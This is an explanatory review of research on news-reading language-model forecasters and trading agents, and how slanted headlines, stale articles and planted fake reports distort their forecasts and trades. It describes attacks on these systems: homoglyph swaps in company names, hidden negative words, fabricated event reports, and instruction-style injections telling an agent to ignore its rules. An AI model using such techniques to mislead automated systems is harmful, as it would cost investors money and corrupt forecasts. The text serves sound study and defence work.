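# Robustness of news-reading language models to misleading headlines and outdated knowledge

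## How a language model turns news into a forecast or a ruling

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers also use these models to answer questions about current news, estimate how likely an event is, trade on that estimate, and decide afterwards whether the event took place. The model's output depends heavily on the articles it receives, some of which will be slanted, out of date or false.

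A forecaster is a system built on a language model that takes a question and some retrieved news and returns a probability or a predicted value.

### From a question to a probability

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster whose basic design researchers still copy. One question in their dataset asked whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April, the day a frozen valve forced SpaceX to call off a launch. Under the question's rule, the answer was Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April.

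The forecaster first writes search queries based on the question's wording. It also writes queries based on sub-questions, because Halawi and colleagues found that direct searches overlook side issues. For Starship, a sub-question might be how long SpaceX usually needs between a cancelled attempt and the next one. The queries go to news search services, which return articles published between the question's opening and a chosen forecast date. Excluding later articles lets researchers test the system on past events as if it were forecasting on that date.

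A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low scores. The same cheaper model summarizes each remaining article, keeping the details that bear on the question. The fifteen most relevant summaries go into the main model's input in order of relevance, along with the question and its rule. The forecasting model therefore reads another model's summaries of articles that were selected largely on their headlines and openings.

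The main model now reasons in writing. It restates the question, sets out arguments for Yes and for No, weighs them, gives a first probability, and then adjusts it after considering how often similar things have happened. Because a single run is noisy, Halawi and colleagues collected six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version they had trained further on successful examples. They combined these with a trimmed mean, a kind of average that reduces the effect of extreme values. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used the same pipeline with smaller models and took the median of five forecasts. If five runs give 0.30, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the mean is 0.68 and the median is 0.75, so the one low forecast has little effect on the median. Neither method helps much when all the runs use the same bad article.

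In the search step, dense retrieval converts the query and every passage in the archive into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's, so a search for "launch postponed" can find a passage containing "liftoff delayed". Hybrid retrieval adds a keyword search, merges the two rankings, and uses another model to re-rank the best candidates. Both methods measure whether a passage is on topic, not whether it is true.

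The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 search much more freely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model, called agents, research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what the last one returned. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs extra searches to settle them. A statistical correction then pushes the resulting probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5. For example, they may return 0.6 where 0.85 would be right.

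The AI company xAI used a simpler method. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, xAI gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The start-up Cassi used the staged pipeline with models from more than one generation. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system also compares its answer with the market price and lets a model reconsider if the two are far apart.

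In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt the Bridgewater system from its published description, which Stadie co-wrote. Their version has ten agents, each making up to six searches and reading five passages per search, so the agents can read as many as 300 passages, counting repeats, before the supervisor starts work. The simple forecasters in the same study read only five passages. Reading more gives a forecaster more chances to find the decisive story, but also more chances to pick up a planted report, which is a fabricated or altered news item that someone publishes so that a model will retrieve it.

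### Memory, retrieved text and the knowledge cutoff

A forecasting model draws on its memory of facts learned in training and on the text that retrieval adds to its input when someone asks a question.

A model's memory ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For example, Alur and colleagues give the cutoff for OpenAI's o3 model as 31 May 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, when the model's memory was already more than ten months old. Without retrieval, such a model cannot provide reliable information about last week's events, and it may describe an outdated situation as current.

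A model may also know about some events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year, the model answered that there was no record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October, but the example is a reason not to treat cutoffs as exact. Zhang and Stadie checked for such knowledge before their experiments by testing five models, without retrieval, on 20 dated events from 2026. Every model answered "unknown" every time.

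According to earlier research that Zhang and Stadie review, when retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model tends to follow the text as long as it is coherent. Developers mostly want this, since new articles should override outdated knowledge, but it also means that models tend to follow false articles that are coherent.

Dates cause problems in retrieval too. Websites revise pages without changing the publication date, and search engines often get the date a page first appeared wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. In a test on past events, a leak like this reveals the answer to the forecaster and makes it look skilled. Lu and Zhang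 avoided the problem by using the date on which a web crawler had collected each article instead of the article's stated date, which ranged from 1995 to 2029.

### Prediction markets and rulings

Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays a fixed amount, say one dollar, if the event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 62 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 62%, ignoring fees and other frictions. Someone who thinks the true chance is 80% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

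News moves these prices quickly. Alur and colleagues give the example of a market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June Elon Musk announced that Grok 4 would be released just after 4 July, and the implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. The market paid out on Yes on 22 July.

Every market has written rules that define the event and the deadline, and usually name a resolution source, which is the website, agency or body of reporting used to settle the market. Resolution is the decision on which outcome occurred, and therefore on who gets paid. The resolver makes this decision, and can be a person, a vote or, increasingly, a language model. For a model, resolving a market is close to forecasting. It reads the rules and the news published about the event, but returns an outcome instead of a probability.

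The Starship question shows why the exact rule matters. The rocket left the pad on 20 April and broke up about four minutes later. News outlets widely and correctly reported an explosion. The question still resolved Yes, because the rule required only that the rocket leave the launchpad intact and under its own power. A resolver going by headlines could easily have ruled No.

### Scoring a forecast

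The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.163. If a false article had lowered only the first forecast, to 0.2, its squared error would be 0.64 and the average would rise to about 0.363. That is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

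The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p.

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and calculate the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.7 and five happen, and gives thirty events a probability of 0.1 and three happen. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is their weighted average, 0.05.

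Neither number means much alone. In Lu and Zhang's set of 500 questions, 15% resolved Yes. A program that answered 0.15 to every question would have been perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.127, much better than their best news-reading forecaster's 0.184, even though it could not distinguish one question from another. Brier scores are best compared on the same questions.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that releases 1,000 questions every two weeks about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest from databases, for example on whether protests in a given country will increase by 10%. The benchmark provisionally scores forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's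 crowd forecast, then uses the real outcome once the question resolves. The leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 0.5 scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

When ForecastBench began, superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison relies on extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024, but contests with live human opponents give similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professional forecasters beat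 a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance.

Early evidence that reading the news improves forecasts was discouraging, and Karger and colleagues found that their best model did not use retrieval. Alur and colleagues attributed this to crude searching and to the practice of giving models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the ForecastBench questions drawn from markets, letting their own model run searches improved its score from 0.116 to 0.085 without access to market prices, which themselves scored 0.096. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only 76 such questions and the team was testing its own product. But Halawi and colleagues had also found that giving news to an otherwise unchanged GPT-4 improved its score from 0.206 to 0.186. Good retrieval therefore seems to help a lot, which also means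 that inaccurate articles can make forecasts much worse.

### Where errors get in

Errors can enter at different points, and the Starship question offers an example of each.

An editor or reporter can present a true event misleadingly when writing the story. For example, the headline "SpaceX calls off Starship launch" might run above a report that the company will try again within days. The headline is accurate, but a model that sees little else could lower its forecast for a launch far too much. Selective coverage can have a similar effect even when each article is fair.

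An article from 16 April saying that Starship would fly the next day was correct when it was written but outdated a day later, and an archive will go on returning it. The model's memory can also be outdated, and limiting a search to new articles won't remove what the model learned in training.

An invented event enters the process when somebody publishes it. For example, a planted report might state that regulators had withdrawn Starship's launch licence when they had not. Even a careful reader could not recover the truth from the report itself, so the forecaster has to find contradicting evidence elsewhere or doubt the report without it.

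Planted reports differ from prompt injection, a better-known attack in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or document, hoping the model will obey them instead of its user. The fabricated articles that Zhang and Stadie tested describe an event without giving instructions or a forecast, and the model draws the conclusion itself. A developer can defend against prompt injection by training the model to ignore commands in retrieved text and by screening articles for them, since news stories don't normally address the software reading them. Planted reports need a different defence, because a forecasting model has to use what the articles report.

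## Slanted, altered and invented headlines

Many news-reading programs process little more than a story's headline. Halawi and colleagues' forecaster drops articles based largely on their titles and openings, and some trading programs read only the headline. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes a headline about Nvidia's shares surging 13% above an article reporting that Microsoft's shares had fallen 1%. A program that reads only headlines would miss the news about Microsoft.

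A headline can also mislead when every word in it is true. *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Rony, Haque and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". Researchers had found this link in people who drank more than 700 millilitres of tea at over 60°C. But the article also mentioned a 2016 warning from the International Agency for Research on Cancer about any drink hotter than 65°C. Someone who saw only the headline might think that switching to equally hot coffee would remove the risk.

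### Spotting a misleading headline

In 2024, Rony and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 both the headline and the article for 60 stories. It flagged 15 of the 18 headlines that all three human annotators considered misleading, and wrongly flagged one of the 23 that all three accepted. It flagged five of the 19 headlines on which the annotators disagreed. The models in that test are now far out of date, but newer ones still have to classify borderline headlines on which people disagree.

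Researchers have also built specialized detectors, many of which compare a headline with its article. *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* (2026) traces their development from a 2016 classifier based on linguistic and statistical features to a 2023 system that treats the title and paragraphs as points in a network. A program that has discarded the article can't make this comparison, and the wording of the hot-tea headline alone doesn't reveal the problem.

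Recent models can detect some slant from a headline's wording. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) collected 29 pairs of real Chinese headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative version. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was on a five-point scale. Every model rated the manipulative versions higher on average, by 0.59 to 1.32 points.

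### How wording changes a model's judgement

The models were swayed by slanted headlines even when they noticed the slant. Zhou and Zhang's main experiment used 30 real and 30 invented events, each with five headlines. One headline was neutral, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle, or a passive restatement of the neutral version. Four models (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, five times each.

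Emotional wording raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with the neutral headline, depending on the model, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Within each model, the ratings of the same event under emotional and positive wording differed by 1.05 to 1.40 points, on a scale that spans four points. All four models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones, so they could apparently recognize the slant when asked about it, but they did not correct for it when rating the event.

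The effect was smaller for headlines that editors had published. In the 29 real pairs, the manipulative version raised severity ratings by 0.19 to 0.54 points. These results are probably a better guide to everyday news than those from the headlines Zhou and Zhang wrote for the experiment.

Such wording is fairly common. Zhou and Zhang also graded 63,926 headlines that three Chinese outlets published between January and September 2026, on a five-level scale of intensity. The top two levels, which cover suspense, threats and combinations of several devices, accounted for 6.8% of headlines at the state news agency Xinhua, 10.1% at China News Service and 17.2% at Jingchu Net. The share was 25.2% for health news and 7.3% for finance. The most common device was a startling number, which appeared in about a fifth of all headlines.

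Supplying the article body with the headline reduced the severity bias by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. If those percentages also apply to the emotional headlines, Dots would still be off by about 0.2 points and MiMo by about 0.35. Supplying the article is therefore an easy and useful precaution, but the headline still affects how the model interprets it.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to forecasting, since a model could rate an event as more severe without changing its forecast of what happens next. The emotional headlines also replaced exact figures with approximate ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of emotion from that of vagueness. Zhou and Zhang made 16,591 successful calls to the models but covered only 60 events, and they reported averages without confidence intervals that account for differences between events.

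Like the models, people rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading than neutral ones. The difference was 0.76 points, within the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06, but twenty participants are too few to show whether models are more or less sensitive to these verbs than people.

### Who is said to be speaking

The name attached to a text can change a model's judgement as much as the wording. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. In one condition the statement had no named source, and in the others the researchers attributed it to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

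With no source given, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. For statements on international politics, the drop was about 24 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest that naming the author's nationality led it to judge whether an opinion suited the author instead of whether the argument was sound. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to follow Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the supposed author was American. Germani and Spitale chose these extreme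 cases to illustrate the mechanism, and most of the average effects were much smaller.

The experiment concerned opinions, and its source labels were nationalities and AI models, so it doesn't establish that a false report becomes more believable under the name of a respected newspaper. It does give a reason to check how source labels affect a model before relying on it to weigh them sensibly.

### One altered day in a trading program

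A trading program turns what it reads into purchases and sales, so researchers can measure the effect of a changed headline in decisions and money. Rizvani and colleagues built one that trades ten large US stocks, with at most one decision per stock per day. One part of the program forecasts each stock's next price from past prices. Language models match each headline to a company and score its tone from −1 to 1. The program averages the tone over seven days and calculates

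signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average tone,

where the two weights add up to 1. It buys if the signal is above a threshold and bets on a fall if the signal is far enough below zero. Over 14 months of historical data, from February 2024 to April 2025, the program returned 19.22%. A version without news returned 7.9%.

Rizvani and colleagues then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, replayed all 14 months, and repeated this for each stock on each day with news about it. They tested two alterations that human readers could not see. One replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. The program failed to match 99.1% of these headlines to the company, so it missed that day's news about the company. The program's total return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average. The other added negative words that a web browser hides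 but software still reads. It reversed the tone score of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the total return by 3.18 percentage points on average.

The abstract gives a larger figure, a loss of up to 17.7 points in annual returns. This is the worst result among several thousand replays, and it covers the full 14 months rather than a single year. It came from altering the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, which left a total return of about 1.5%. Altering the headlines about Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. One changed trade affects how much money is available for every later trade, so a small change can greatly raise or lower the final return.

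For the same reason, the average loss is hard to interpret. Rizvani and colleagues compared every altered replay with the same clean one. Replays with harmless changes, such as a headline dropped at random, would help to separate the loss caused by the deception from the loss caused by disturbing a profitable run of trades.

Most of these results come from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. OpenAI's o3 matched 88.4% of the headlines with swapped letters to the right company, while GPT-5 matched 50%. The swaps changed o3's return by only 0.5 points on average. But its return on clean news was 16.8%, below the best finance model's 19.5%, so a firm choosing a model on past profits would have picked a more fragile one. A simple cleaning step that restored the original letters reversed the swaps every time.

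### Invented reports

The swapped letters work by disrupting how the software processes text, rather than by introducing a false claim. An invented headline can be ordinary text, and it takes little computing to produce. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) had 14 small models write 28,000 fake headlines. The models rarely refused, and several took less than 0.4 seconds per headline on a desktop computer.

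False news moved markets long before language models were used for trading. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account on 23 April 2013 and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes, S&P 500 companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

To measure the effect on a modern agent, Wang and Saxena built a small trading agent around GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. In a single call, the model receives recent price data, the agent's holdings, its spending limit and a block of news, and returns a decision to buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. They recorded its decision for each of 15 US stocks without invented news, then added one invented item and counted a success whenever the action or the number of shares changed.

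Invented information changed the trading agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Attacks that instructed the agent, for example to ignore its trading rules, succeeded in 14% of 3,000 runs. When Wang and Saxena repeated the clean runs 150 times, no decision changed, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. They argue that because the agent's job is to trade on news, a false report gives it a reason to trade under its own rules, while an instruction to abandon those rules conflicts with its job.

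The 62% is an average over several kinds of invented content, some of which don't resemble headlines. Reports of a specific event, such as the arrest of a company's chief executive, succeeded most often, at 79%. Fake technical indicators succeeded 65% of the time, and claims that several sources agreed succeeded 62% of the time. Selective lists of evidence and vague claims about market mood each succeeded about half the time. The selective lists also told the agent to decide on that evidence alone, which is an instruction, so the two types of attack overlap slightly. Some of the instruction attacks targeted tools that the agent didn't have, but excluding them raises the 14% only to 16%.

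The agent usually drew the conclusion that the false report suggested. In a separate test with 22 invented market events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the intended direction, such as buying after good news. For vague claims about mood, the figure was 52%, little better than chance. However, the experiment had no placebo article, and Wang and Saxena acknowledge that simply adding a block of text may account for part of the effect.

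Fake indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. The share of decisions changed ranged from 34% for Microsoft stock to 87% for Amazon. In a smaller test on five stocks, an agent with a conservative trading policy changed 28% of its decisions, compared with 70% for an aggressive one.

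This dependence limits how much can be concluded from the overall figure. All 3,750 runs start from 15 clean decisions on a single trading day, ten to hold and five to buy. The average success rate was 68% for the hold decisions and 48% for the buy decisions, so a day with more planned purchases might well have produced a lower overall figure.

### Credibility cues

Wang and Saxena also changed the wording of five successful reports, one feature at a time. A report of a chief executive's arrest originally changed the decision in every run. When they removed either the attribution to an official source or the words that marked the news as urgent, it never did, although the alleged arrest was the same. Wording that called a report unconfirmed cut success rates by 60% to 80%.

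The evidence for the drop from 100% to 0% is thin. Wang and Saxena tested each report on only one stock, with five runs per wording, at a setting that makes repeated runs nearly identical. The result may therefore reflect a single borderline decision changing from sell to hold. They note that an earlier study of forecasters found no effect from the claimed publisher. The two findings may be compatible, since that study varied the name of the outlet and this one varied the text of the report. A small change in belief can also flip a choice between three actions, but would move a probability only slightly.

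Real breaking news has the same features, including named officials and urgent wording, so an agent that ignored every report with those features would miss many of the events it is meant to trade on.

The agent mostly ignored false reports about other companies, which changed its decisions only 7% of the time. But when Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines for each of three stocks, a false report about the company itself still changed every decision. The extra headlines were general market commentary, so none of them contradicted the report. A denial from the company would be a more realistic test, which they leave to future work.

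### Why the success rates differ so much

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate of 26.67%. The test replayed 60 days of Bitcoin trading from March and April 2023, so the attack changed the agent's decision on 16 days. A method adapted from earlier fake-news research changed it on nine days.

Wang and Saxena were free to invent dramatic events, but Liu and colleagues set themselves a harder task. They made small edits to genuine stories, such as changing a figure or the stated cause of a price movement, and discarded versions that strayed too far from the original or that a detector could easily flag.

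The two teams also delivered their items differently. Wang and Saxena placed the invented item directly in the model's input, so their 62% applies only when a false report has already reached the model. In the Bitcoin study, the agent saw an altered story only if its search retrieved it, and it also had genuine news and its memory of earlier days to draw on. Altered stories made up 69% of the items retrieved. Liu and colleagues call this an exposure rate, but it is a share of items rather than the share of runs in which the agent retrieved at least one altered story.

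On some days, the Bitcoin attack changed the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident or unusually afraid of losses, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without these changes, the success rate was 23.33% (14 of 60 days). Given all these differences, the gap between 62% and 27% is weak evidence about whether stock-trading agents are easier to fool than Bitcoin-trading agents.

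Profits are an even less reliable way to compare attacks. The Bitcoin agent earned 23.50% without altered news and 22.27% with it, but three less successful attacks raised its return to between 39.86% and 52.73%. Wang and Saxena also found higher profits when they gave their agent invented good news every day for two months. Across six stocks, accounts that began with $10,000 ended with an average of $1,309 more than with clean news. Buying happened to be profitable, but the agent was trading on false information, and the largest fall in its account's value was 7.9 percentage points deeper than with clean news.

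In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), fake news clearly reduced a trading agent's returns in a one-month replay with about 100 US stocks. The agent, which could choose its own tools, earned 7.81% without extra news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake stories. Genuine news also more than doubled the volatility of its returns and led it to put up to 80% of its money into one stock. Because the agent bet heavily on what it read, false stories cost it more.

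A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with fake stories. Yan and colleagues call this close to its clean performance and conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected it. But they report no matching run with genuine news, and the agent's clean returns in their other tests were below 1%, so the fake stories may even have raised its return. The agent did spread its money more widely, which would limit the damage from any one false story.

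### Real traders, larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena chose a cheap model for their agent because an ordinary investor might run it on many stocks every day, and because a slow model would lose the brief advantage of reading news early. There is a market for such agents. In 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. It is unclear which models those customers use, though, and Wang and Saxena's agent, a single call to GPT-4o-mini, is about as simple as a trading agent can be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 academic systems, including some with layered memories and one that combines a language model with trial-and-error learning.

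Professional firms may also be harder to reach with false news. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people in financial technology, and 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare their news. A false report posted on social media would first have to get into such a feed. Even so, 24 of the 27 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade. The sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents know the industry.

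More capable models resisted some types of false information. Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest items on two larger models, using five stocks and three runs each. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed. The average counts invented events twice, because two of the five items were of that type.

| Model | Invented event | Vague market mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | Average |
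|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators and the fake agreement, apparently because they contradicted the real market data in its input, but it had nothing to check an invented arrest against. GPT-5 was more cautious about invented events. It didn't act on the report of an arrest for the two stocks it would otherwise have held, although the same report changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on the other three. GPT-5 was surprisingly easy to mislead with fake indicators, but this could be a quirk of the particular item, since the test used only one item of that type and five stocks.

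These tests may understate the problem because they labeled each false item as adversarial. In another experiment, Wang and Saxena removed the label and placed the item at the top of the feed like any other headline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then changed 46% of its decisions, up from none. The other three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, changed between 60% and 72%. This experiment covered only three stocks and used the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger models are now available, and their rates could be quite different.

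How the agents were organized had a larger effect than the choice of model. Wang and Saxena compared their single agent with three teams, using eight stocks and five types of false item. The single agent changed 75% of its decisions. The rate was 28% for a team in which a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. It was 9% when three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which passed a combined assessment to the trader, and 74% when three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided.

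The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, so none of the teams filtered it out. In the team with an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary that weighed the story against other evidence, and usually declined to act. In the team that debated, the analysts discussed the story until they seemed to agree on it, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

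Other work suggests that adding agents doesn't by itself protect a system. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* reports weaknesses in every role tested, from analyst to risk manager. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) finds that negative social media posts can shift a team's beliefs and worsen its returns, but that some team structures reduce the effect. *TrustTrade* (2026) adds credibility scores when combining agents' views, although the agents' reports can still contain slant and omissions.

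The team with an aggregator is the most promising design in these experiments, but its 9% could partly reflect a reluctance to act on any dramatic news. Wang and Saxena checked that it traded about as often as the single agent on ordinary news. That check is weak because both traded only one of the eight stocks. A better test would give the team a true report of a chief executive's arrest and see whether it sold.

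## How genuine news coverage misleads forecasts

A forecaster that reads only accurate articles can still do worse than it would with no news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked for such cases by asking four models the same 150 questions with and without news.

Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. They discarded thinly traded, personal and trivial questions, which left 392, and drew 25 from each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question with YES or NO and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models then answered again with up to ten news snippets in their input. Karkar and Chopra got the snippets by searching for the question's wording on the search service Exa, with results limited to articles published by the date the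 question opened. They deleted any later articles that the search returned.

News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment from 68% to 40%. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 12 points on finance and 7 on sports, and barely changed on politics. It fell by 5 points on geopolitics, 10 on technology and 14 on entertainment. Overall, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2%.

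These figures are very noisy. With 25 questions per model and category, each question is worth 4 points and the standard error is about 10 points. The two largest changes are each a net swing of seven questions. At best, the news corrected seven of GPT-4.1's finance answers and spoiled none. If news were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, all seven changes would go the same way about 1.6% of the time, and the study makes 24 such comparisons. The improvement in finance across all four models is more suggestive, but the models all answered the same 25 questions with the same snippets, so their results aren't four independent tests.

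GPT-5 got no worse in any category, and its total rose from 94 correct answers to 99.

The study's Brier scores have a separate problem. Karkar and Chopra define the confidence figure as the probability of YES, but in their examples the models reported their confidence in whichever answer they gave. One model that put the chance of YES at 34% answered NO with a confidence of 0.66. If the scoring formula treats 0.66 as the probability of YES, this correct answer gets a squared error of 0.44 instead of 0.12.

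Something like this seems to have happened often. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, with a Brier score of 0.40. A correct answer should have a squared error of at most 0.25, because its probability is on the right side of 0.5. A wrong answer has an error of at most 1. The highest possible score is therefore 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which is below the reported 0.40. GPT-4.1's geopolitics score with news is also higher than its accuracy allows. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, since they depend only on the YES or NO answer.

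### Recency bias

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways that news misled models, giving one case of each but not counting how often they occurred. The first is recency bias, which means giving recent news too much weight compared with longer-run patterns.

One question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model lacked the index's current level, so it considered several possible levels and gave a probability of 34%. The news snippets included reports that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their year-end targets to 6,050. With these, the model put the chance of a 0.8% rise in two days at about even and raised its forecast to 54%, but the question resolved No.

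Karkar and Chopra conclude that headlines overrode a sound expectation, but the model's written reasoning suggests a narrower mistake. Even without news, the model had put the chance at 50–65% if the index was already at 6,000 or above, and the news correctly showed that it was roughly there. The model went wrong in estimating how often the index gains 0.8% in two days. If daily changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the chance is about 29%. The model also counted the strategists' upgrades as evidence for YES, although a year-end target is of very little use in predicting the next two days.

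Following recent news often makes forecasts more accurate. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked newer models whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026. Without news, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and put the chance of another hold at 60–83%. After they read about a split vote, rising inflation and the governor's guidance, none put it above 30%, and the bank did raise the rate.

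Whether a model overreacts may depend on what it remembers of its own earlier forecasts. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) searched for news about open prediction-market questions every two days, saved the results, and later replayed them to several models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash kept notes between rounds, its forecasts moved about three quarters as much as the market price. Without memory, they moved about a quarter more than the price, and in the same direction only half the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that models also tended to change their forecasts too little in EvolveCast, an earlier experiment that used 1,613 pairs of questions and news items.

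### Rumour overweighting

The second failure is treating speculation as fact. The example question, which opened on 11 April 2025, asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Karkar and Chopra report that the model answered NO until it read headlines from late April and May saying that tariffs were "likely" to reach 150%, then switched to YES. The mistake would be to confuse talk of a tariff with a tariff in force by the deadline.

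However, in the reasoning printed in the paper's appendix, the model answered NO both times, while its probability of YES rose from 0.12 to 0.42. Headlines from late April should not have been in its input, since the question had opened on 11 April. The reports it cited were about recent increases, to as much as 145%. The model had apparently not known about these, so it had good reason to raise its forecast.

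Wang and colleagues asked language models whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September 2026. When the models could search only the web, four put the chance between 50% and 75%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. No launch took place. When the models used a news archive that lacked the social media report, none put the chance above 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a claim's specificity influences models' forecasts more than who made it and when.

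### Definition drift

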